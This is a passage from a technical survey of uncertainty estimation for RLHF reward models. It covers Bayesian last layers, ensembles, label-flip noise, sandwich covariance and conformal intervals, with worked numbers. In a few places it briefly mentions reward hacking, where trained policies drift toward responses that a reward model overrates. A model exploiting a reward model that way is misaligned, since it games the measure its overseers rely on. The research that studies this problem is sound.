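The same approximation could in principle cover every weight in the network, but Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply it only to the last layer. They explain that the size of the Hessian grows with the square of the number of weights. For Pythia-70M, the small language model they used, which has 70 million weights, the full Hessian would take up about 20 million gigabytes. Computing it would also require a pass over the whole dataset, which grows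 as new labels arrive, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions, in which case the inverse of the Hessian is not a valid covariance. The last layer has about 512 weights, so its Hessian takes up about a megabyte. Cercola and colleagues compute it after ordinary training, which they leave unchanged.

These savings come from treating the representation as known. If the language model represents a question about Icelandic tax law much like an everyday chat, the formula will give the reward estimates for its answers a small standard deviation, however unreliable those estimates are.

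The offset problem also affects the standard deviation of a single reward. Suppose one feature records whether the prompt is about tax. It has the same value for both responses, so it cancels in every $d_i$ and the comparisons provide no information about its weight. With $\lambda=0.01$, that weight keeps its prior standard deviation of 10, and so does the reward of any response about tax, even if the gap between the rewards of two such responses has a standard deviation of 0.22. The standard deviation of the gap is more useful for comparing responses to the same prompt.

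The strength of the prior is also easy to get wrong. The formulas above sum the losses over all comparisons. The formulas in *RewardUQ* use the average loss for the fit but the summed loss for the Hessian, with the same $\lambda$ in both. With 62,000 comparisons, this makes the prior 62,000 times stronger in the fit than in the Hessian.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the Bayesian last layer with a simpler alternative that covers every set of last-layer weights within a fixed distance of the fitted ones. This region is equally wide in all directions, whereas the region defined by $H$ is narrow in directions where many comparisons constrain the weights and wide elsewhere.

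### Leaving out the weights

Recomputing $H$ takes a lot of computation when labels arrive in batches, because each new fit changes every $w_i$. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024), which uses the uncertainty to choose the next comparisons for annotators, replaces $H$ with a matrix that omits the weights, so each new comparison only adds its own term $d_id_i^\top$ to the existing sum. *RewardUQ* does the same to keep its evaluation practical.

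For A and B, the unweighted sum is 100 instead of 21, so the standard deviation is 0.10 instead of 0.22. With the same data, the 95 per cent interval for the share of annotators who prefer A shrinks from 60–78 per cent to 66–74 per cent. Dividing the standard deviation by $\sqrt{0.21}$ corrects it, but only because all the comparisons are of the same pair. Comparisons with a gap of zero need a correction factor of 2 and those with a gap of 4 need 7.5, so no single factor works for a whole dataset.

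An error that affects all pairs equally doesn't matter for finding the most uncertain pair, and the theoretical guarantee in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* holds with either matrix. Such an error matters more for error bars. *RewardUQ* sets its bounds at ±0.5 standard deviations for the Bayesian layer, compared with ±2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout. For A and B this would give a gap of $0.85\pm0.05$, when the correct 95 per cent interval is $\pm0.43$. In real models the multiplier and the mismatched prior also affect the bounds, so the size of the error is hard to predict.

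Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoid repeated refitting in another way. They use Bayesian filtering, a technique from tracking and control, to update a distribution over the network's parameters as labels arrive. They report better calibration and shorter running times than other Bayesian methods, but they tested their method on control benchmarks, not language models.

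The main methods give these standard deviations for the gap between A and B when 70 per cent of annotators prefer A:

| Method | 100 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct standard error | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| Ensemble with different seeds | 0 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| Dropout at a rate of 10 per cent | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bayesian last layer, weak prior | 0.22 | 0.022 |
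| Bayesian last layer without the weights | 0.10 | 0.010 |

### How the noise model sets the width

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty depend on assumptions about aleatoric uncertainty. This is easiest to see with ratings. If each rating equals $\theta^\top z$ plus Gaussian noise with an assumed standard deviation $s$, the posterior is exactly Gaussian, and its Hessian is

$$H=\frac{1}{s^2}\sum_i z_i z_i^\top+\lambda I.$$

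The ratings determine where the posterior is centred, but its width depends only on the prior, the assumed noise and which responses annotators rated.

The responses rated 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, 5, 5, 1 therefore get the same error bar here too, and with a very weak prior, doubling the assumed $s$ doubles both error bars. A bootstrapped ensemble would show more uncertainty where the ratings disagree, but it would give the unanimous ratings a spread of 0. That is too confident after four ratings, and assuming a fixed noise scale avoids it.

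With comparisons, the votes do affect the width, because they determine the fitted probability and therefore the weights. More disagreement makes the gap less uncertain, because it is hard to estimate exactly how rare an outcome is from the few times it occurs. For 100 comparisons, the standard error of the gap is 0.20 when annotators split evenly, 0.22 when they split 70 to 30 and 0.33 when they split 90 to 10.

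### Ten reward heads on the same data

Banerjee and colleagues set out to measure how much reward models differ when they have the same configuration and the same data. They first trained one reward model on a public collection of about 50,000 comparisons, stopping when the loss reached 0.3. They then added nine more linear heads beside the original one, froze the rest of the network and trained all ten heads for another half pass over the data. This second stage took seven hours and trained 20,480 weights, 2,048 in each head. The ten models share all their other weights, although Banerjee and colleagues describe them as independently trained. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) reported the same experiment earlier.

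All ten heads scored the preferred responses in four parts of RewardBench. The variance across heads ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4 in each part, so a typical standard deviation was about 2. Even a plain, factual answer to the question of who created Superman received widely different rewards. Offsets between heads could explain part of this variation, but they cancel in the gap between a head's rewards for the preferred and rejected responses. These gaps also varied substantially across heads, so offsets cannot be the whole explanation.

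Banerjee and colleagues attribute the variation to limited data and random optimisation. Their design makes random optimisation look more important. When the representation is frozen, the pairwise loss for a linear head has no separate local minima, so fully trained heads would agree wherever the comparisons determine the weights. These heads were probably not fully trained. The learning rate was 0.00001, and their optimiser changes a weight by at most roughly that amount per step. Over 2,060 steps with a falling learning rate, a weight could move by about 0.01. Random starting weights are often around 0.02 in size, so much of the measured spread may be left over from the starting values.

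The experiment shows that this training recipe can produce very different rewards, which is a good reason not to rely on one head. It is weaker evidence about how far 50,000 comparisons determine the reward, because training the heads for longer would probably reduce the spread without any new data. Ten complete models could also differ in their features, which this experiment could not measure.

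Banerjee and colleagues also derive a variance by prompting a language model to imagine a diverse population judging the style of a text. The model gives a range $[a,b]$ of likely scores, wider if people would disagree strongly. They treat the score as uniformly distributed over this range, which gives a variance of $(b-a)^2/12$. Their policy training uses this number in the same way as the variance across heads, although it describes imagined disagreement between people rather than differences between fitted models.

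### Errors that every member shares

The spread of an ensemble measures how much its members differ from one another, so it does not include any error they share. Suppose each member's error on a response has variance 1, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. The expected squared spread is $1-\rho$, while the average of $K$ members has an error variance of $\rho+(1-\rho)/K$. With ten members and a correlation of 0.9, the spread is about 0.32 and the typical error of the average is 0.95, three times as large. Adding members hardly reduces this error, because the shared part does not average out.

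Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model share errors. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

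The differences appeared when one reward model picked the best of several responses and the others scored its choice. Reward models from the same pretrained copy as the first gave the chosen response higher scores than reward models from other copies did. If the response was chosen partly because the first model overrated it, the others from that copy tended to overrate it too. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed would miss much of this error. When choosing from 16 responses, two reward models from different copies picked different ones more than half the time, on both summaries and helpfulness.

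Pretraining several language models from scratch is too expensive for most developers, and it doesn't remove every shared error. Eisenstein and colleagues found that even reward models with different pretraining could all overrate the same features, such as list formatting. They think this happens because policy training produces responses unlike those in the preference data, and the models all extrapolate to them in the same wrong direction. They suggest that dropout may fail in the same way. Dropout provides even less variety, since all its masks apply to a single trained network.

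Using different families of language model would add more variety. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and Gemma systematically favour different values, even when the source and amount of preference data are the same. The paper traces these differences to the probabilities that the base models assign to text. Ten heads on a frozen Llama would therefore share Llama's bias, and their spread would not show it. An ensemble with members from both families would have a larger spread on responses that the two families score differently, but the spread alone wouldn't show which family was closer to what annotators want.

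## How wrong noise assumptions distort rewards and error bars

The members of an ensemble usually share a noise model as well as a pretrained network, so the spread of their predictions does not include errors caused by a wrong noise model. Some wrong noise assumptions leave the rewards about right and only make the error bars too narrow, while others also change the rewards.

### Randomly flipped labels

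Suppose annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but misclicks then reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random. A label favours response A if the annotator chose A and the label survived, or chose B and a misclick reversed it. With a true reward gap of $\Delta$, this has probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta).$$

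If 10 per cent of labels are reversed, this probability always lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The usual loss knows nothing about misclicks and fits the gap that would produce the same share of votes without them, which can never exceed $\log 9$, or 2.2. For 100 comparisons of one pair, the typical results are:

| True gap | Labels favouring A | Fitted gap | Standard error, usual loss | Standard error, flips included |
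|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 86% | 1.83 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 90% | 2.18 | 0.33 | 15 |

Small gaps shrink to about $1-2\varepsilon$ of their true size, here 0.8, and large gaps shrink much more. The stated uncertainty doesn't account for this shrinkage. For a true gap of 3, the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.26 to 2.40, which excludes the true value. More data of the same kind only narrows the interval around the wrong number, and with 10,000 comparisons it would run from 1.78 to 1.89.

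The direct remedy is to use the probability above in the likelihood, so that each label contributes $-\log[\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\sigma(\Delta)]$ to the loss, where $\Delta$ is now the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the loss per label never exceeds 2.3. At a gap of 8, a contrary label pulls the gap down with a slope of 0.003, compared with almost 1 under the usual loss, because a misclick is a much more likely explanation than a real preference. The last column of the table shows the standard errors under this likelihood, assuming $\varepsilon$ is known. At a gap of 6 the standard error is 15, so the labels put almost no upper limit on the gap.

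The flip rate $\varepsilon$ is hard to estimate. If 86 per cent of labels favour A over B, a reward gap of 1.83 with no flips fits them perfectly, and so does a gap of 3 with 10 per cent flips. A third response can help, as it can with the choice between logistic and normal noise. Suppose A beats B by 3, B beats C by 3, and 10 per cent of labels are flipped. A developer who ignored the flips would add the two fitted gaps of 1.83 and expect A to win 97.5 per cent of comparisons with C, but the true figure is 89.8 per cent. If the other two probabilities were known exactly, about 60 judgements of A against C would reveal this difference, but it would take about 58,000 if the true gaps were 0.5. Only lopsided comparisons carry much information about the flip rate, and even there, a minority who sincerely prefer the worse response would look the same as misclicks. A network that has memorised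 its training labels would also make the estimated rate far too low.

Labels that contradict the true ranking are not necessarily a problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which differed from the noiseless ones in 33.6 per cent of 300,000 comparisons. The scaling trend predicted by the paper's theory still held, with a slightly looser fit. The usual loss accounts for such contradictions, which are common when two responses have similar true rewards and rare when the rewards are far apart. The 10 per cent flip rate in the table does more damage to large gaps because it is the same for easy and hard comparisons.

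### Losses that do not need the flip rate

Reward models can still rank responses well above chance when many of their training labels are random. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a quarter, half or three quarters of the training labels with random ones, their reward model averaged 80.4, 75.7 and 72.2 per cent on one benchmark. With all labels random, it averaged 53.2 per cent, close to guessing. These scores depend only on ranking, so they don't show how much the gaps between rewards had shrunk.

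Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, look for losses that keep the right ranking whatever the flip rate. They use losses for which $\ell(\Delta)+\ell(-\Delta)$ is a constant $K$. One example is the sigmoid loss, $\ell(\Delta)=\sigma(-\Delta)$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is reversed, the average loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon K.$$

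The flips rescale the loss and add a constant, so the same rewards minimise it for any flip rate below one half. However, the size of the reward gap $\Delta$ no longer measures how strongly annotators prefer one response. If a share $q$ of annotators prefer A, the average sigmoid loss is $q-(2q-1)\,\sigma(\Delta)$. For any $q$ above one half, this keeps falling as the gap grows, so a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference both push the gap towards infinity. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses recover the order of responses but not their rewards. They prove that, with unlimited data, the right order is enough for training to improve on the reference policy. This guarantee is modest, because a policy can improve on the reference and still be far from the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty.

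They also consider flips that are more common in one direction, and argue that randomly swapping the two responses turns these into symmetric flips at the average rate. This works if annotators favour the first response and the order was already random, but not for an example they give, an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses regardless of quality. Suppose 60 per cent of unbiased labels would favour an older model's response, and bias switches 40 per cent of those labels to GPT-4's. The older model then gets only 36 per cent of the labels, whichever response comes first, and no loss can recover the true ranking from those labels alone.

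Their first experiment used 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with labels that followed the Bradley–Terry model and then random flips. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model gave the larger digit the higher reward. In the second, they trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model directly on 20,000 preferences from each of two datasets, and GPT-4o-mini compared its answers with reference answers. The ramp loss is another symmetric loss, which falls in a straight line and then stays flat. All figures are percentages:

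| Loss | Digits, no flips | Digits, 20% flips | Digits, 40% flips | Anthropic HH wins, no flips | Anthropic HH wins, 40% flips | UltraFeedback wins, no flips | UltraFeedback wins, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Logistic, corrected with the true flip rate | – | – | – | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |
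| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |

With unlimited data, the logistic loss would also put every pair of digits in the right order, since symmetric flips shrink reward gaps without reversing them. Its poor accuracy probably comes from the network memorising flipped labels over 100 passes through the data. On the language tasks, the sigmoid loss was already ahead by 1.3 and 3.0 points without added flips, and its lead grew to 2.5 and 5.2 points with 40 per cent flips. Part of its advantage may therefore have little to do with robustness, although the original datasets also contain some mislabelled pairs.

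The second row's result is more surprising. That method uses the true flip rate to construct a loss whose average equals the loss on clean labels, yet it did no better than ignoring the flips. The correction mainly restores the size of the gaps, which may not affect a win rate much. It also makes the loss from each label noisier.

All these methods assume that every pair's label is equally likely to be flipped. Nishimori and colleagues point out that annotators are more likely to mislabel pairs of similar responses than pairs of distinct ones.

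### Labels that repeat one another

If annotators are a random sample of the population, correlation between their labels need not bias the rewards, but it makes the data less informative than the same number of independent labels would be.

Consider $m$ labels with the same variance $v$, any two of which have correlation $\rho$. Independent labels would give their average a variance of $v/m$. Here it is

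$$\frac{v}{m}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Suppose a developer collects five votes on each of 1,000 pairs, and the votes on a pair have a correlation of 0.5 after subtracting the reward model's predicted probabilities. This could happen if many pairs have peculiarities that the model doesn't represent, such as an ambiguous prompt. The design effect is $1+4\times0.5=3$, so the 5,000 votes provide as much information as about 1,667 independent ones. Error bars that treat all 5,000 as independent are too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt3$, about 1.7.

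A much weaker correlation can matter more if it extends over more labels. If 50 annotators label 200 pairs each and errors by the same annotator have a correlation of only 0.02, the design effect is 5. The 10,000 labels then provide about as much information as 2,000 independent labels, and error bars that ignore the correlation are too narrow by a factor of 2.2. Adding new annotators would help, but having the same 50 label more pairs would hardly help, because at this correlation they can never provide more information than 2,500 independent labels.

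The loss of information also depends on which effect is being estimated. If annotators differ in how much they like long answers, each person's errors will tend to favour either longer or shorter responses. The usual formula then greatly overstates the certainty of the estimated effect of length, but may be nearly right for the effect of accuracy.

### Honest error bars around the wrong reward

Statisticians have a standard correction for error bars that depend on a doubtful noise model. Let $\hat\theta$ be the fitted weights, which minimise the total loss on the data, and let $\theta^*$ be the weights that would minimise the average loss with unlimited data of the same kind. Write $g_i$ for the derivative of the loss on comparison $i$ with respect to the weights, evaluated at $\theta^*$. The total derivative is zero at $\hat\theta$. Expanding it around $\theta^*$ gives

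$$0\approx\sum_i g_i+H(\hat\theta-\theta^*),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\theta-\theta^*\approx-H^{-1}\sum_i g_i,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. If the comparisons are independent, the covariance of $\sum_i g_i$ is approximately $J=\sum_i g_ig_i^\top$, and the covariance of the fitted weights is therefore

$$H^{-1}JH^{-1}.$$

This is called the sandwich covariance, because $J$ sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $g_i=(p_i-y_i)\,d_i$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability, $y_i$ the label and $d_i$ the difference between the two representations. If the model is right, $(p_i-y_i)^2$ averages $p_i(1-p_i)$, so $J$ approximately equals $H$ and the formula reduces to the usual $H^{-1}$. If the model is wrong, $J$ still reflects the actual errors. When labels are correlated within groups, such as all the labels from one annotator, one adds up the derivatives in each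 group and computes $J$ from the totals. In the example with five votes per pair, this makes $J$ three times as large as $H$ and widens the error bars by the required factor of 1.7.

The sandwich correction doesn't change $\hat\theta$. It gives valid error bars for $\theta^*$, the best-fitting version of the wrong model, which need not be close to the truth. For the three responses A, B and C, the true gaps are 3 between neighbours and 6 between A and C, and misclicks reverse 10 per cent of labels. Fitting each pair separately would give gaps of 1.83, 1.83 and 2.18, but the first two don't add up to the third. A reward model gives each response a single number, so its gaps must add up. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted gaps are 1.46, 1.46 and 2.92. With 100 labels per pair, the gap between A and C has a standard error of 0.28 by the usual formula and 0.31 by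 the sandwich formula. Both intervals end below 3.6, although the true gap is 6.

The best-fitting reward also depends on which comparisons are in the data. If nobody had compared A with C, the fitted gap between A and B would have been 1.83 instead of 1.46. A reward model that is the best compromise for one set of responses may not be the best for the responses a policy later produces.

Ensembles have the same limit. When comparisons are independent, the spread of a bootstrapped ensemble approximates the sandwich standard error, so its members' estimates would converge on 2.92 as data accumulated. Training the members from different seeds would not help either, because each would minimise the same misspecified loss.

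*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the excess loss of a fitted reward model by a stochastic error, which comes from limited data, and an approximation error, which comes from the network's inability to represent the true reward exactly. The analysis assumes that the noise model is correct. An incorrect noise model adds another error, which neither more data nor a larger network removes.

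They also prove that errors in the rewards matter less when preferences are clear. If the best response beats the alternatives by a wide margin on most prompts, a developer who always picks the highest-scoring response will usually still pick the right one. Without this condition, their bound on the loss from picking wrong responses is proportional to the cube root of the squared error in the rewards. With very clear preferences, the bound approaches the squared error itself. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 would then add 0.001 to the bound instead of 0.1. This result applies to picking the highest-scoring response, whereas training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards.

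### Annotators with different noise scales

If some annotators are noisier than others, assuming a single noise scale distorts rewards in much the same way as flips do. Suppose half of annotators multiply every reward gap by 2 before choosing and the other half multiply it by 0.5. A model with a single noise scale then fits a true gap of 0.5 as 0.60 and a true gap of 2 as 1.79, so their ratio shrinks from 4 to about 3.

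Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate the multiplier and the reward together, with error bars for both. In their model, an annotator with characteristics $x$, such as age or education, prefers A with probability

$$\sigma\big(s(x)\,\Delta\big),\qquad s(x)=\psi_0(x)+\gamma^\top\psi(x).$$

The reward is a weighted sum, with weights $\theta$, of features $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ that are chosen in advance. Fixing the coefficient of $\psi_0$ at 1 sets the scale, which comparisons alone cannot determine. The model also allows a negative multiplier for annotators who tend to choose the worse response.

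With $\gamma$ fixed, any local minimum of the loss in $\theta$ is a global minimum, and the same holds for $\gamma$ with $\theta$ fixed, but the loss may have several local minima when both vary. Liu, Lu and Sun therefore alternate between one gradient step in $\theta$ and one in $\gamma$. They prove that the squared error falls to a level proportional to $1/n$ for $n$ comparisons if the starting values are close enough to the true values and the two sets of parameters do not interact too strongly. With enough steps, the estimates have the same approximately Gaussian distribution as the maximum likelihood estimates.

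The resulting standard errors take account of not knowing the multipliers. For $\theta$, the information in the data is

$$I_{\theta\theta}-I_{\theta\gamma}\,I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1}\,I_{\gamma\theta},$$

where each $I$ is a block of the expected second derivatives of the loss. The first term is the information there would be if $\gamma$ were known, and the second is what estimating $\gamma$ uses up. With one parameter of each kind, $I_{\theta\theta}=100$ and $I_{\theta\gamma}=I_{\gamma\gamma}=50$, the information falls from 100 to 50 and the standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.14.

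In simulations with 600 comparisons, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true reward 95 per cent of the time at each of four test points. With 200 comparisons, they contained it 92 to 94 per cent of the time. The simulated annotators followed the assumed model exactly, so these results support the mathematics but don't test whether the assumptions hold for real annotators.

Liu, Lu and Sun then applied the method to PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by 1,500 people from 75 countries, which gave 42,306 comparisons. The intervals for the annotators' characteristics are very narrow. For example, being 55 to 64 years old raises the multiplier by 0.283, with an interval from 0.277 to 0.289. But the formula for the intervals treats all the comparisons as independent, and each person supplied about 28 on average. Errors shared across a person's comparisons are a particular problem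 here because the person's age is the same in all of them. A correlation of 0.05 between those errors would make the intervals about 1.5 times as wide. Liu, Lu and Sun interpret the multiplier as rationality but, as in other reliability models, it would also be low for careful people with minority tastes.

Their interval for a reward gap, by contrast, seems too wide. It adds the variances of the two estimated rewards, on the grounds that the two responses come from different language models. But both rewards depend on the same estimated weights, so their errors are correlated, and the error from whatever the two representations share should cancel. The right variance uses the difference between the representations, as in the Bayesian last layer. In one example, two film reviews have rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the gap runs from −1.14 to 1.18. Across 805 prompts, with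 every interval that contains zero counted as a tie, one language model won only six more comparisons than it lost. Better intervals might have separated the two models more clearly.

### Intervals without a noise model

Quantile regression is one way to construct intervals for ratings without assuming a particular shape for the noise. It predicts, for instance, the value that 90 per cent of ratings fall below. For a quantile $\tau$, the loss is $\tau$ times the size of the error if the rating is above the prediction and $1-\tau$ times the size of the error if it is below. With $\tau=0.9$, the loss for predicting a point too low is nine times the loss for predicting a point too high, so the average loss is lowest when 90 per cent of ratings fall below the prediction. A model that predicts the 5th and 95th percentiles this way gives a 90 per cent interval, although a network trained on limited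 data may get the percentiles wrong.

Conformal prediction corrects such intervals using ratings kept out of training. In the simplest version, a developer measures the absolute error of the model's prediction for each of 99 held-out ratings. The interval for a new rating is its prediction plus or minus the 90th smallest of those errors. If the new rating comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the interval contains the rating at least 90 per cent of the time. This guarantee requires no noise model and holds even for a very inaccurate reward model, though the intervals would be wide. It does require exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the new and held-out ratings is equally probable.

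The coverage guarantee holds only on average over prompts. If 80 per cent of prompts are everyday questions with 95 per cent coverage, and the rest are difficult ones with 70 per cent, the overall coverage is 90 per cent. The intervals also cover labels rather than true rewards. Suppose three quarters of annotators would rate a response 5 and the rest would rate it 1. Even if a developer knew these proportions exactly, an interval that contains the next rating 90 per cent of the time would have to include both 1 and 5, and its width would come entirely from aleatoric uncertainty, here the variation among annotators.

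A conformal set for a comparison between A and B can contain one label, both or neither. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives intervals for reward gaps from these sets, which requires assuming the Bradley–Terry model. If the sets miss the actual label at most 2 per cent of the time, the true gap can imply a miss probability above 20 per cent for at most one pair in ten, since more such pairs would push the overall miss rate above 2 per cent. So when the set contains only A, the method keeps every gap that gives A a probability of at least 0.8, meaning every gap above 1.39. When the set contains both labels, it keeps every gap, so the method never gives a finite interval. Its 90 per cent guarantee also depends on the noise model. If the true label probabilities differ from the Bradley–Terry ones by 0.02 on average, the bound on the error rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent.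 If 10 per cent of labels are flipped and the true gap is 3, the probabilities differ by 0.09 and the bound rises to 55 per cent.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines quantile regression and conformal prediction in a method called UARM. The reward model predicts quantiles at equally spaced probability levels for each response and uses the median as the reward. Neighbouring quantiles divide the rating scale into bins of equal predicted probability, which are narrow where the model predicts that ratings will cluster. For each held-out rating, UARM finds the smallest number of adjacent bins whose narrowest block contains the rating. The conformal step then uses these counts to choose one number of bins for all new responses. Each response's interval is its narrowest block of that many bins, so interval widths can vary between responses,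 which the simple version doesn't allow.

Pan and colleagues prove the usual guarantee, which holds on average across responses, and a stronger one that holds for each individual response as the amount of data approaches infinity. The stronger guarantee requires that the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones and that the ratings of each response have a single peak. A response that gets mostly 5s, some 1s and nothing in between violates the second condition.

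Pan and colleagues tested UARM on three datasets of ratings by measuring prediction errors on the half of the test responses for which each method was most confident. On HelpSteer, UARM's average squared error was 0.387, compared with 0.396 for the best alternative and 0.433 for an ensemble. UARM also had a lower error than the best alternative on UltraFeedback (0.383 compared with 0.403) and PKU-SafeRLHF (0.013 compared with 0.042). The results suggest that narrow intervals pick out responses with predictable ratings. But each method chose its own half and made its own predictions, so the errors reflect the quality of both the uncertainty estimates and the rewards. Pan and colleagues do not report how often the intervals contained the rating. They claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their experiments include no policy training, which they leave mostly to future work.

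UARM is meant for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several responses to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. UARM multiplies each response's deviation from the average by a weight that falls as the interval gets wider. The weight formula divides the full width of a 90 per cent interval by 1.64 to get a standard deviation, but under Pan and colleagues' Gaussian assumption, it should divide the half-width. The estimated noise variance is therefore four times what it should be. If the true rewards and the noise both have a variance of 1, the response gets a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5. The method also gives less weight to responses that people disagree about, even when the average rating is well established.

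### When the policy changes the responses

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals may become unreliable if policy training shifts the distribution of responses far from the held-out data. For any such shift, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance $\rho$ between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) gives a version of this bound.

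The bound is nearly useless for policy training. If a policy generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, responses below the 83rd percentile of reward make up 83 per cent of the original distribution but only 5 per cent of the distribution of kept responses. The total variation distance between the two is therefore 0.78, which lowers the guarantee from 90 to 12 per cent.

Actual coverage need not fall that far, but the drop can be large. In the earlier example, the responses are equally good and their rewards have Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1. If annotators rate them without noise, a 90 per cent conformal interval is the reward plus or minus 1.64. For the highest-scoring of 16 responses, the interval contains the true rating only if none of the 16 rewards is more than 1.64 too high, which has a probability of $0.95^{16}$, or 44 per cent. For the highest-scoring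 of 100, the probability is less than 1 per cent.

Weighted conformal prediction can restore the guarantee by weighting each held-out rating by how much more often the new policy produces such a response. In the best-of-16 example, the right weights would widen the interval from ±1.64 to ±2.48 and reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 held-out ratings to about 120. The weights are hard to calculate for text, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says this kind of difficulty, which is worst in high-dimensional spaces, has held back conformal methods in practice.

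Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, try to avoid this difficulty. They have a language model reduce each response to a short list of judgements, then estimate the weights by training a classifier on these lists to tell the current policy's responses from the original ones. This assumes that responses with the same judgements have the same distribution of true rewards before and after policy training. The assumption could fail if the policy learns to produce responses that the language model overrates.

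In their toy task, a small language model picks one of several candidates whose true rewards are known. Coverage averaged over training was between 92.6 and 94.4 per cent for every method, against a target of 90. One method was a version of UARM, but all the methods used the reweighted intervals, so the result does not show what coverage UARM's own intervals would have had. An average over all of training could also hide low coverage towards the end. The best policy chose the top candidate only 39 per cent of the time, so none of them had optimised very far.

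In a second test, *C-GRPO* (2026) trains and calibrates a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measures coverage on other subjects. Coverage stayed well above the theoretical lower bound even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But the bound is loose, so coverage could exceed it and still miss the 88 per cent target. New subjects are also a different kind of shift from a policy that searches for overrated responses.

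Lee and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with both methods. Range-GRPO averaged 42.7 per cent on mathematics benchmarks and 56.6 per cent on others, compared with 39.1 and 50.0 for UARM. But Range-GRPO also differs from UARM in comparing responses two at a time and giving less weight to comparisons that involve wide intervals. A response's signal can therefore change from negative to positive, which cannot happen with UARM's weights. The better scores could come from this difference, the reweighted calibration or both.

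## Testing whether the uncertainty estimates are right

Checking an interval's coverage requires ratings that can fall inside or outside it. Developers train most reward models on comparisons, where each label records only which response won, so the usual tests compare predicted preference probabilities with how often responses win.

### Calibration error and proper scoring rules

The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins, such as all those between 0.6 and 0.7, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed share of wins:

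$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\bar y_b-\bar p_b\,\big|.$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ is the average prediction in that bin, and $\bar y_b$ is the share of those comparisons that the first response won. Suppose a model gives the first response a probability near 0.6 in 300 comparisons and near 0.8 in another 100, and the first response wins 57 per cent of the 300 and 70 per cent of the 100. The ECE is $0.75\times0.03+0.25\times0.10$, or about 0.05. Chance inflates the ECE slightly, so a perfectly calibrated model would typically score about 0.02 on 3,000 pairs spread evenly over ten bins.

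A reward model can have a low ECE even if it cannot distinguish good responses from bad ones. *RewardUQ* tests models on every pair in both orders, because the order is arbitrary, so the first response wins exactly half the time. A model that gives every response the same reward always predicts a 0.5 probability that the first response wins, so its ECE is zero whatever the annotators chose. The same model would have an accuracy of zero, because *RewardUQ* counts equal rewards as a wrong prediction.

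Proper scoring rules catch this failure. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. The Brier score and the cross-entropy, also known as the log loss, are both strictly proper. If all the predictions in a bin equal $p_b$, the average Brier score is

$$\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,(p_b-\bar y_b)^2+\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b).$$

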